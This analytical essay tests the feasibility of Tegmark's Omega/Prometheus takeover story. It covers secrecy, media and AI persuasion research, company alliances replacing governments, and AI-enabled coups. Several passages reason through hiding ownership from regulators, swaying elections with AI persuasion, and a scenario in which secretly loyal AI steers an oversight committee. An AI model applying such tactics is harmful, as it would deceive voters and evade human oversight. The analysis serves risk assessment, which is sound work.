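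Secrecy itself can be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short account of his life. Handing improved algorithms to colleagues helps the Omegas avoid a similar gap in publishing at first. Hiring scientists then creates one, because large numbers of leading researchers stop publishing at about the same time.

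The Manhattan Project also had the government's help in keeping its secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, the director of wartime censorship asked editors in June 1943 not to mention atomic energy. The official history credits patriotism and loyalty to soldiers with keeping most workers quiet. The Omegas' employees have no comparable reason to keep a secret they discover, and the Omegas can't threaten them with prison. The Omegas also have to hide from the governments that helped protect the bomb project, and for longer than the three years that project took.

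### If a government notices

In one of Tegmark's chapter 4 variants of the plot, the Omegas fail to hide from the state. Armed federal agents raid the company without warning, arrest the team as a threat to national security and seize its technology for the government. Tegmark concedes that it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance even with the technology of 2017, and that advances in AI may make it harder. The raiders could instead work for a foreign government or a competitor. In any of these cases, the CEO would lose control over the use of Prometheus, however good his intentions.

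Grimes's formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, so this risk adds to the percentages above. Outsiders could also discover Prometheus without the public finding out, since an intelligence service would have good reason to keep quiet until it was ready to seize or copy the AI.

The data centres would be easy to find. In the story they run largely on solar power, and a centre that uses 100 megawatts around the clock would need about ten square kilometres of solar farm, which anyone can see in satellite images. Suppliers would know about the chip orders, and grid companies would know about any power lines. None of this would reveal what the computers were doing, and by late 2026 large data centres are common enough that a few more might not stand out. An investigator would learn more by asking who had paid for them.

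Finding out who really owns a company can be difficult. Britain has had a public register of the people who control its companies since 2016, but in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that had opened similar registers to everyone. The United States passed a law that required many companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. A group that wants to hide its ownership can set up its firms where the disclosure rules are weaker.

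The Omegas would find it harder to hide from institutions that ask direct questions. Banks have to check their customers' identities, which would be a problem for the Omegas because they invented thousands of Mechanical Turk workers. In a large American merger, the buyer must tell the competition authorities who ultimately controls it. The Omegas could lie, but each lie would leave a record and probably require another person to know about it.

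In the story, the Omega Team keeps its start-ups off the stock market, so they don't have to publish the detailed reports required of listed companies. The firms say they stay private because shareholders would object to their spending on community projects. They don't need outside investors because Prometheus makes so much money.

### What AI companies can hide today

AI companies routinely use models before the public can, and they sometimes decide not to release a model at all. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this "internal deployment". They expect the companies that build the most advanced future systems to be the first to use them. In the story, the Omega Team uses Prometheus only internally and never releases it.

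Outsiders still learn a good deal about unreleased models. Newspapers described some of GPT-6.1 Astra's worst behavior even though OpenAI had held the model back. But Anthropic kept much of the most useful evidence out of METR's published assessment. So the public may know that a stronger model exists without knowing how much stronger it is, whereas the Omegas would have to hide both facts.

Laws differ on whether they cover a company's internal use of AI. Some exempt research without making clear where research ends and everyday use begins. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. It also protects employees who handle serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The Omegas' cybersecurity specialist, who talks the team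 out of selling games, would be the sort of employee it protects.

But Prometheus might not count as a frontier model under the law, because a model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations to qualify. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, and Prometheus is supposed to be exceptionally efficient. The reporting rule also covers only companies that earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a smaller company could go from its first dollar on Mechanical Turk to $100 million a day before it had to report anything. A data-centre technician who became suspicious wouldn't normally qualify for the law's whistleblower protection.

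People do speak out, even when it means losing their jobs. The Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026 that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Both criticised companies whose work the public already knew about, which is easier than revealing a secret project. Still, they show a weakness in the CEO's recruiting, because he picks people for their idealism, and idealists may be especially likely to go public when they think their employer is doing something wrong.

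AI could reduce this risk by replacing the people who might talk. In the AI Futures Project's takeover scenario, the chief executive tells nobody what he is doing, and a few obedient employees give him the access he needs because they think he is investigating spies. With only one insider, Grimes's formula gives at most a 0.12 percent chance of a leak over five years. The AI Futures Project recommends early transparency rules and tamper-proof monitoring of everyone at such companies, so that discovery wouldn't depend on an accomplice revealing the plan.

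The Omegas can't keep their operation small, because they refuse to let Prometheus control machines or go online. People have to buy the advertisements, run the data centres and build the chips. Tighter confinement therefore makes secrecy harder, because the team has to hire more people to do the work it doesn't trust Prometheus to do.

### A capability for months or an empire for years

A new capability would be the easiest thing to hide for a short time. If 1,000 people know about it, the formula gives a 0.2 to 10 percent chance of exposure over six months. Real companies let many more employees than that use their models, and some news gets out, but outsiders can remain unsure of a model's abilities for months. At the story's speed, the Omegas would need only days to get far ahead.

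The Omegas' ownership of a worldwide business empire is much less likely to stay secret for years. It involves too many contracts, bank accounts and lawyers, and each new company adds more. Part of this secret gets out even in Tegmark's story, where the buyers of rival news networks later turn out to belong to the Omegas. He doesn't explain who found out or why it made no difference.

A leak after a few years might come too late. Hagen discusses an argument by the philosopher Lee Basham that reporters can't do much with a story their superiors think is too damaging to run. In the Omega scenario, those superiors increasingly work for the Omegas. A whistleblower would also have to persuade people who get their news from the team's channels and often owe their jobs to its companies. The Omegas are most vulnerable in the first two years, when their lawyers already have the ownership chain on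 paper and independent journalists still have large audiences.

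## Could media and education win elections around the world?

To take over the world through elections, the Omegas need their news channels and courses to produce landslides in country after country.

### Trust first, persuasion later

In the first phase of their news strategy, the Omegas' channels win trust through thorough local reporting and investigations that expose scandals. In politically divided countries, the Omegas use proxies where possible to buy each side's most influential channel. They then remove the advertisements and slowly add their own material. Viewers keep watching the channel they trust and don't know that it has the same owner as the channel they hate.

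In countries with censorship, the team follows the internal slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth" (Nautilus).

The second phase is persuasion. Each side's channel still criticises the other, but drops the personal attacks and focuses on concrete disputes about money and power. To calm a conflict between two countries, the Omegas release separate documentaries in each country that give a more balanced account of how the conflict began. Popular shows start to include likable characters from the other country. Tegmark compares these characters to the sympathetic minority characters who helped the civil rights and gay rights movements.

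The online courses give the Omegas another way to reach voters. They suit learners at any level, from a 40-year-old who can't read to a biologist catching up on cancer treatments. Many are free, and teachers use them in class. People who would avoid a party broadcast may happily watch a good history course, even if it is part of a sequence of linked videos the Omegas designed to persuade them.

### Seven slogans

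The channels promote seven slogans meant to wear down every existing centre of power. Tegmark doesn't explain each one, so some of the reasons in this table are inferences.

| Slogan | How it helps the Omegas |
|---|---|
| Democracy | Voters choose more of the world's leaders, and the Omegas' media influence voters |
| Tax cuts | Governments have less to spend |
| Cuts in government social services | People depend less on the state |
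| Cuts in military spending | States have less force to resist with, and arms companies lose business |
| Free trade | Governments can't shield local firms from Omega companies |
| Open borders | Governments lose control over who lives and works in the country |
| Socially responsible companies | Omega firms take over public services and get the credit |

The old elites lose power too. Established business owners can't compete with companies that Prometheus advises, and political parties and religious groups have no media operation to match the Omegas'. The Omegas' candidates present themselves as centrists. They call the right greedy and warlike, and accuse the left of taxing, spending and stifling innovation.

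Prometheus also selects candidates and grooms them for office. Deciding a party's nomination could take far fewer votes than winning a general election. Suppose 100,000 people in a district vote in the general election, and 10,000 of them vote in one party's primary. If 500 primary voters switch from one candidate to another, the margin moves by 1,000 votes, or 10 points. In the general election, the same 500 people would move the margin by one point. A group that got its preferred candidates nominated by both main parties wouldn't need to care which party won.

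### What television has done to votes

Viewers choose channels they already agree with, so a survey can't show whether a channel changed their minds. Researchers have looked instead for places that received a channel more or less by accident.

Fox News, a conservative American channel, started in October 1996 and was on cable in about 20 percent of towns by November 2000. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years, depending on their cable companies. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared presidential voting in 9,256 towns with and without the channel. The Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it. The effect was smaller where viewers had more cable channels.

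Few people watched Fox News at the time, so a small change in the vote total could mean a large effect on those who did. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel persuaded 3–8 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, if viewers include anyone who remembered watching it in the past week. The estimate is 11–28 percent if viewers include only people who watched for at least half an hour.

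*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40 percent of the places the earlier study counted as having no Fox News on cable did have it. With better data, the effect on the vote falls to 0.26–0.36 points.

The study uses channel numbers to estimate the effect of Fox News on voting. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and Fox News got different numbers in different towns, largely depending on which slots were free when it arrived. A typical difference in position led to about 2.5 extra minutes of viewing a week. Among people who watched more for this reason, the Republican vote rose by 0.3 points. The liberal channel MSNBC had no clear effect, so a slant alone doesn't guarantee influence.

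Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of who watches which channel and how viewers' opinions change. In the model, removing Fox News from cable would have cut the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the audience roughly doubled and the channel moved to the right.

They also simulated a situation close to the Omegas', in which one owner controls CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. By 2008, the Republican vote share would have been 29 points higher if all three channels had been slanted as effectively as possible for the Republicans than if all three had been slanted for the Democrats. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the owner cares only about votes and not about profit. It is also a long extrapolation from a natural experiment that changed viewing by a few minutes a week.

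Entertainment can also influence votes. Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s, about a decade before he entered politics. It showed almost nothing but light entertainment and films, and had no news programmes until 1991. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) used differences in signal strength caused by terrain to compare towns that could receive Mediaset before 1985 with similar towns that got it later.

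Early access to Mediaset raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by about one point in 1994, and the effect lasted through five elections, until 2008. The effect was close to 10 points among people who first got Mediaset before the age of 10 or after 55. The older viewers had become attached to the network and were more likely to watch its pro-Berlusconi news once it began. The Omegas also start with entertainment and add news later.

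Mediaset affected children differently, in a way that may not help the Omegas. Those who grew up with Mediaset did worse on reading and math tests as adults and took less interest in public life, which made them more open to Berlusconi's simple language. The Omegas' excellent courses should have the opposite effect. Children also take years to reach voting age, and the Omegas start winning elections well before then.

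Ordinary campaigning does even less than television. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was about zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded. The Omegas would therefore gain little from buying more ordinary campaigning, and a channel that people watch for years is more likely to work.

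### How many viewers would have to switch?

Suppose the Omegas' channels reach 40 percent of voters and persuade one in ten of those viewers to change sides. Then 4 percent of all voters switch, and because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, the margin moves by 8 percentage points. That is more than the popular-vote margin in every US presidential election from 2000 to 2024.

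But many viewers would already support the Omegas' side. If half do, the channels must convert one in five of the rest to get the same result. The table also gives the results for the lowest and highest persuasion rates that DellaVigna and Kaplan found for Fox News.

| Voters reached | Viewers who switch | Share of all voters who switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 10 | 4% | 8 points |
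| 40%, half of them opponents | 3% of the opponents | 0.6% | 1.2 points |
| 40%, half of them opponents | 28% of the opponents | 5.6% | 11.2 points |
| 40% | 1 in 4 | 10% | 20 points |
| 80% | 1 in 8 | 10% | 20 points |

If the parties start level, a 60 to 40 landslide requires a 20-point change in the margin. If the Omegas' channels reached 40 percent of voters and half of those viewers already supported their side, they would have to convert half of the opponents who watch. The measured effects of television are therefore large enough to decide close elections, but winning landslides everywhere would take much stronger effects.

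### Can an AI persuade people better than television can?

Unlike a television channel, which shows everyone the same programme, an AI can answer each person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. The model tried to persuade each person of a particular position, and the researchers then compared people's opinions with those of a control group.

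The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would achieve 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. After a month, 36–42 percent of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Some of the results are less encouraging for the Omegas. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points, so knowing every viewer's background may not make the persuasion sequences much more convincing. Tailoring could still keep people watching, which the experiment didn't test. Conversations with the AI were also 41–52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by an AI. Videos don't allow conversation either, although good films may have advantages over a short text.

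Opinions of candidates seem harder to change, at least in a country as divided as the United States. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a Nature study by Lin and colleagues in which Americans talked with a chatbot for about six minutes about the 2024 presidential election. Chatbots arguing for one candidate moved the other candidate's supporters toward theirs by two to four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift was around 10 points. The American effects were weaker a month later, and the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, since someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 points will still vote against that candidate.

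The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Omegas' viewers don't know that an AI is trying to persuade them, so they might be less on their guard.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. It also moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34 percent after talking with a human.

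The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A news presenter speaks no faster than a rival presenter, so Prometheus would benefit more from chatting with viewers than from writing the evening news.

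When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. An election campaign that relied on single conversations would have to hold them shortly before people voted.

Voters also have to act on their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. People who learned a lot tended to change their opinions, but they were no more likely to sign. So the Omegas' documentaries could convince people who then don't vote, although Fox News did increase turnout.

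### The cost in accuracy

An AI that makes many claims also makes many false ones. In the 2025 British experiments, telling a recent version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive conditions overall, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

This would be awkward for channels whose influence depends on trust. Rival journalists could check the claims and publish the mistakes, but viewers might not notice them on their own. In the 2026 experiments, the number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relationship to whether people thought the persuader had lied.

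Lying doesn't seem to make an AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. An AI that knew more true facts could perhaps be both accurate and persuasive, and Prometheus has read most of what people have written.

The Omegas' news can be accurate and still be dishonest. David Rand, a senior author on both the British and the Nature studies, says in a report by The Good Men Project that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." The Omegas' internal slogan describes the same technique.

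### AI in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns now use AI routinely. Deck (2026) cites a count by the journalism organisation Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent on such ads in the 2024 elections, which implies they spent only about $60,000 then. Groups linked to the Republican Party produced 90 percent of the ads.

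The true figure may be higher, because researchers can count only the ads they spot. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found at least 164 by early September and called its count too low. In October, Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos didn't disclose the use of AI.

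None of these figures shows that the ads won votes. PolitiFact found that one group's AI-made ads in the Texas Senate race had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times, but that count may include repeat views and people who scrolled past. Some ads may hurt the side that pays for them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence of a backlash, partly because many Americans distrust AI.

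The Omegas could easily outspend these campaigns, since their media company makes $100 million a day and so takes in $187 million in less than two days. They also make things that people want to watch, whereas the midterm campaigns mostly used AI to make advertisements, which people tend to avoid.

### Hostile camps, rival persuaders and closed countries

The Omegas give each political camp its own channel, because even very persuasive channels would fail if half the country refused to watch them. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, viewers' taste for like-minded news limits a channel's influence, because the people it could most easily convert avoid it. A channel that starts on the viewer's side and only later shifts its position avoids this problem.

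The channel could lose viewers as it moves towards the centre, but the American evidence suggests that it might gain more than it loses. The model estimates that by 2008 a more centrist Fox News would have added about 35 minutes a week to its average viewing time of roughly an hour. This assumes that the other channels keep their political positions, but a new channel could win over the angriest viewers by accusing the old one of selling out.

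The separate channels also depend on keeping their shared ownership hidden. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased. News that an AI had written the programmes might do less damage. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages shifted readers' views by an average of 9.74 points, and labelling the author as an AI made no significant difference. The Omegas should therefore worry more about viewers discovering that both camps' channels have the same owner.

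Competition would be a bigger problem. If the Omegas persuaded 10 percent of the viewers in the earlier example and a rival with similar technology won back 8 percent of all the viewers, the net gain would be 2 percent of the viewers, or 0.8 percent of all voters. The margin would move by 1.6 points instead of 8.

Real rivals could probably build such technology. In the 2025 experiments, extra training for persuasion made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that if both sides have equally good AI, the companies that supply it may gain the most power, because they can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. In Tegmark's story, the Omegas are the only supplier and the only user.

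The Omegas also can't win power through elections in countries that don't hold competitive ones. China has about a sixth of the world's people, but it has no competitive national elections and its government tightly controls the media. The Omegas would first have to change the political system, and the government could block their channels as soon as it saw them trying.

Martin and Yurukoglu cite a study of Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, which found that access to an independent television channel, NTV, increased the vote for opposition parties. A state-controlled company took over NTV in 2001. In Tegmark's story, the Omegas patiently build a reputation in such countries and let their stories spread by word of mouth. But the last holdouts fall only to coups and uprisings, so even in the story media and education don't win over every country.

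Democracies can shut out media owners too. The European Union banned the Russian state channels RT and Sputnik in 2022. Judges in three Italian cities ordered the confiscation of Mediaset's transmitters in 1984 because the network was broadcasting illegally. The government of Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, rescued the network with an emergency decree. The Omegas would need allies like Craxi in many countries, which is presumably why Prometheus advises them on whom to flatter and whom to bribe.

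### Could years of exposure do more?

No experiment has tested anything like the Omegas' whole strategy. The AI studies mostly measure the effect of one conversation with a stranger, and the television studies measure the effects of channels that people made without help from superhuman AI. In the story, someone might watch Omega dramas every evening, follow Omega news and take Omega courses for years, while the people around them do the same.

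Some evidence suggests that long exposure matters. The estimated effect of Fox News grew almost fourteenfold in eight years, and a few extra years of Mediaset still influenced votes more than two decades later. Repeated conversations might also add up. If each one left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, as in the 2026 follow-up, monthly conversations for two years would produce a shift of 46 points. Later conversations would probably achieve much less, because people would have heard the arguments before, but even a tenth of that total would be about 5 points.

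The Omegas are also unusually well placed to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the conditions that made AI most persuasive, such as a 14-minute discussion of politics, are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part. The Omegas already make the shows that people watch for pleasure and the courses that people take to get ahead, so they don't have to start with politics.

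The added effect of Prometheus's intelligence is harder to estimate. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling a 10-point effect would take about two million times as much computing power. Better training methods produced larger gains. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. Prometheus could discover methods nobody has tried, and with billions of viewers it could test thousands of them at once.

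There may also be a limit to how far anyone can change people's minds, however clever the technique. The Omegas can get around that limit because their companies also give people work, schools and health care, and voters who see their lives improving need less persuading.

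## Could a company alliance replace governments?

After winning elections gives the Omegas friendly governments, the last step of their plan is to make governments irrelevant. Parties that follow the seven slogans cut taxes, which leaves the state less to spend on schools and clinics. Omega companies fill the gap with community projects that people like better. Voters then see less reason to pay taxes, so the next cut is easier to pass.

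These projects focus on culture, caregiving and community life where the state already provides a lot, and in poorer regions they also provide basic services. The Humanitarian Alliance, which coordinates them, even expands into countries that have largely missed out on the technology boom. By the end of the Nautilus text, the alliance provides by far the best public services in the world, and the traditional roles of national governments have become "increasingly redundant and irrelevant."

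### What goodwill costs

Tegmark thinks the Omegas can win over the poorest half of humanity with a modest fraction of their profits, because he puts that half's share of world income at about 4 percent. The World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* puts the share at 8 percent in 2025, up from 6 percent in 1980. The 2.8 billion adults in this half have an average income of about $5,100 a year, so doubling their incomes would cost about $14.3 trillion a year. The Omegas' media company takes in $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year, which would give each of those adults $13 a year.

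The actual cost might be lower. The report's figures imply a total world income of almost $180 trillion, but world output at market exchange rates was about $117 trillion in 2025, so they seem to be adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. The table shows the cost if a dollar buys two and a half times as much there, and also what Tegmark's own 4 percent would imply.

| How the poorest half's income is counted | Cost of doubling it for a year | Multiple of $36.5 billion |
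|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion adults at $5,100 each | $14.3 trillion | 391 |
| The same, if a dollar buys 2.5 times as much | $5.7 trillion | 156 |
| 4 percent of $117 trillion | $4.7 trillion | 128 |

The media company earns far too little to pay any of these sums, but by this stage of Tegmark's story the Omegas also own the leading firms in most industries. Even so, the lowest figure, $4.7 trillion, is about 29 times the $161 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco earned in 2022, one of the largest annual profits in history. For $4.7 trillion to be a modest fraction of the Omegas' profits, say a fifth, they must earn about $23 trillion a year, which is a fifth of the world's output.

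Tegmark's reasoning works better if the Omegas have already displaced the rich. The top tenth of adults receive 53 percent of world income, so 15 percent of that group's income would double the incomes of the poorest half. In the story, the old business elite owns an ever smaller part of the economy, and the income it loses goes to companies willing to share it. The Omegas can afford to win the world's gratitude only once they own much of the world economy, so they can't use it to gain that ownership.

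They could also spend less. Raising the poorest half's incomes by a tenth would cost between $0.5 trillion and $1.4 trillion a year, and might win many votes. Some of what the Omegas offer, such as online courses, costs almost nothing to copy, but care for the elderly requires workers. If robots put a billion people out of work and the projects hired half of them at $5,100 a year, wages alone would cost about $2.6 trillion a year.

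Ordinary people who were counting on a pension fund are hurt, because Omega companies stay off the stock market and their competitors' shares keep falling. In rich countries these people are numerous and likely to vote. The Alliance would need to compensate them too, and they would expect far more than $5,100 a year.

### Outspending every government

The Alliance's budget eventually "dwarfs" the budgets of all governments combined. Governments together spend roughly $40 trillion a year, a little over a third of world output. To match that, the Omegas would have to multiply the media company's revenue by about 1,100, which takes ten doublings. Revenue doubled every 18 days in the site's early months, but nothing that large can keep growing that fast. At one doubling a year, matching government spending would take a decade.

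If tax cuts halved national budgets to $20 trillion and the Alliance spent three times as much, its $60 trillion budget would equal half of world output in 2025. If world output had tripled by then, that budget would be only 17 percent of it. But world output has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1800, according to the World Inequality Report, and would take 50 years to triple at that rate. The Alliance can therefore outgrow governments within a decade or two only if Prometheus makes the whole economy grow far faster than it ever has. Robots that do most of the physical work might achieve this, but like the Omegas' other inventions, they would have to be built first.

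A state with a smaller budget could also remain militarily strong. World military spending was $2.7 trillion in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), or about 7 percent of what governments spend. If governments lost half their revenue but kept military spending the same, it would still take less than 14 percent of what remained. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2024, a quarter of 1 percent of all government spending. These states could easily afford to keep those weapons even if the Alliance took over services such as hospitals.

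### Armies, and the power to say no

In Tegmark's story, armies shrink because people stop wanting them. The Omegas' media calm old conflicts until military spending seems largely unnecessary, and political support grows for smaller nuclear arsenals. He doesn't say who keeps the remaining weapons or who commands the police.

Disarmament would also have to happen almost everywhere at once. According to SIPRI, the United States spent $997 billion on its military in 2024 and China spent about $314 billion. If American voters cut their budget by 80 percent and China changed nothing, China would spend over 50 percent more than the United States. The Omegas' channels have the least influence in the countries where voters can't force such cuts, so each democracy that disarms makes those countries relatively stronger.

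The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates the world's political systems, classed 91 countries, home to 72 percent of the world's people, as autocracies in 2024. Most hold some kind of multiparty election, but 35 don't. In the story, the few rulers who hold out all fall to coups or uprisings.

Real coups are much less reliable. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. If ten regimes held out and each attempt had a 50 percent chance, the Omegas would have about a 0.1 percent chance of removing all ten on the first try. With up to four tries at each, the chance would rise to 52 percent, though a ruler who survives one coup usually takes precautions against the next. If Prometheus's planning raised the odds to 90 percent per attempt, the Omegas would have only a 35 percent chance of succeeding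 everywhere the first time.

A failed coup against a nuclear-armed ruler could be catastrophic. Pakistan's army took power in 1999, a year after the country tested nuclear weapons, but it already had the weapons. The Omegas, as outsiders, would have to win over the people guarding the weapons.

Long before anyone needed an army, a government could use its ordinary legal powers against the Omegas' companies. States have often done this to very large firms:

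| Power | Example |
|---|---|
| Taxing | Russia gave the oil company Yukos enormous bills for back taxes and sold off its main subsidiary in 2004. Its chief owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had funded opposition parties |
| Licensing | China halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin |
| Breaking up | The US Supreme Court upheld an order in 1911 that split Standard Oil into 34 companies |
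| Seizing | Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's business in 1951 |

Yukos is the closest match, since it was a rich company with political ambitions. Iran's case ended differently because in 1953 American and British intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister who had nationalised the oil, and foreign companies returned. The oil company got what it wanted only because two powerful states wanted the same thing.

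The Omegas have some protection that these firms lacked. They have spread their business over many countries under unrelated names, so one government can seize only a small part of it. A government that took over a battery factory would not get Prometheus's next design, and it would anger people who rely on the company's clinics. But all of the Omegas' power comes from a single AI in a server room, and the government of the country where it is kept could seize it in one raid.

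### A company that did govern

Companies have ruled territory before. The largest example is the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal. In 1765, after another victory, it obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early 1800s, the Company had an army of about 200,000.

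A famine in Bengal in 1769–70 killed at least a million people, and perhaps many more, while the Company kept collecting taxes. Its finances then collapsed. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in return limited its dividends and reorganised its government in India. The Company's allies in London helped defeat a much tougher bill in 1783, but a year later Parliament set up a government board to supervise its political decisions.

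Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and its remaining trading business in 1833. From then on, the Company administered India on Britain's behalf, and its shareholders drew a fixed dividend of 10.5 percent from Indian taxes. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and Parliament transferred the Company's territory and armies to the Crown the following year.

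The East India Company shows that a business can govern tens of millions of people for generations. But it collected taxes and kept an army, whereas the Alliance relies on gifts and goodwill. The Company also never replaced the British state, since it depended on Parliament to renew its charter, and the rulers it displaced in India belonged to an empire that was already breaking up. The Omegas have to replace every government, including their own.

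British politicians took 85 years to go from first regulating the East India Company to taking over its rule completely, even though its failures were obvious. If the Alliance governed well, politicians would have a weaker case against it and much less time to make it. The British takeover also did not free the people the Company had ruled, because the state kept the empire and ran it itself. A government that seized Prometheus might likewise keep the Omegas' power and use it.

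### A takeover that needs fewer people

The Omegas' takeover is peaceful almost to the end because it relies on people's consent. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), describes how a small group could use AI to take power without that consent.

Nobody has ever been able to rule alone. A leader who seizes power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt can fail. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet leaders tried to take control in Moscow, but key units wouldn't storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need the people who might refuse.

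Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways this could become dangerous. An institution could build AI systems that obey even illegal orders from its leader. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that then spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable ones.

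The AI Futures Project drew heavily on this work for its scenario about a chief executive with secretly loyal AIs. In that scenario, the US government does respond. The president creates an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access to the AI, but the AI is already loyal to him. The AI talks ambitious committee members out of grabbing power and helps persuade the government to merge rival AI projects into his. The Pentagon then asks it to develop AI for weapons. The chief executive never needs to stage a coup, because a friendly president takes office and lets him make the real decisions behind the scenes.

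The group's members guess that there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. The scenario assumes that one company is well ahead of the others. They also think such a takeover is less likely if alignment proves so hard that governments have to slow development and supervise the companies closely.

This route requires much less than Tegmark's, which needs billions of grateful voters, a larger budget than every government's and a good result in country after country. A few people need only control the AI that one powerful state already relies on, and they can then take power through that state's institutions. But the state must first have made itself vulnerable by giving AI enough of its military and government work. The group would also start with only one country and would still have to deal with the others.

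This route is harder for the Omegas because their own rules bar Prometheus from controlling machines directly. Yet their companies sell robots that replace workers in every major physical industry. Although none of these robots is as intelligent as a person, anyone who secretly controlled them could halt transport and food supplies. Tegmark never has the Omegas use this power, but a government that found out who owned the robots would have to assume they might.

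### What governments were doing by late 2026

The Omegas' political plan depends on governments noticing very little and doing almost nothing, but real governments have started to act against AI companies much weaker than the Omegas.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that develop the most advanced models. As the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains, it can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or recalled. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers only when those discussions aren't enough.

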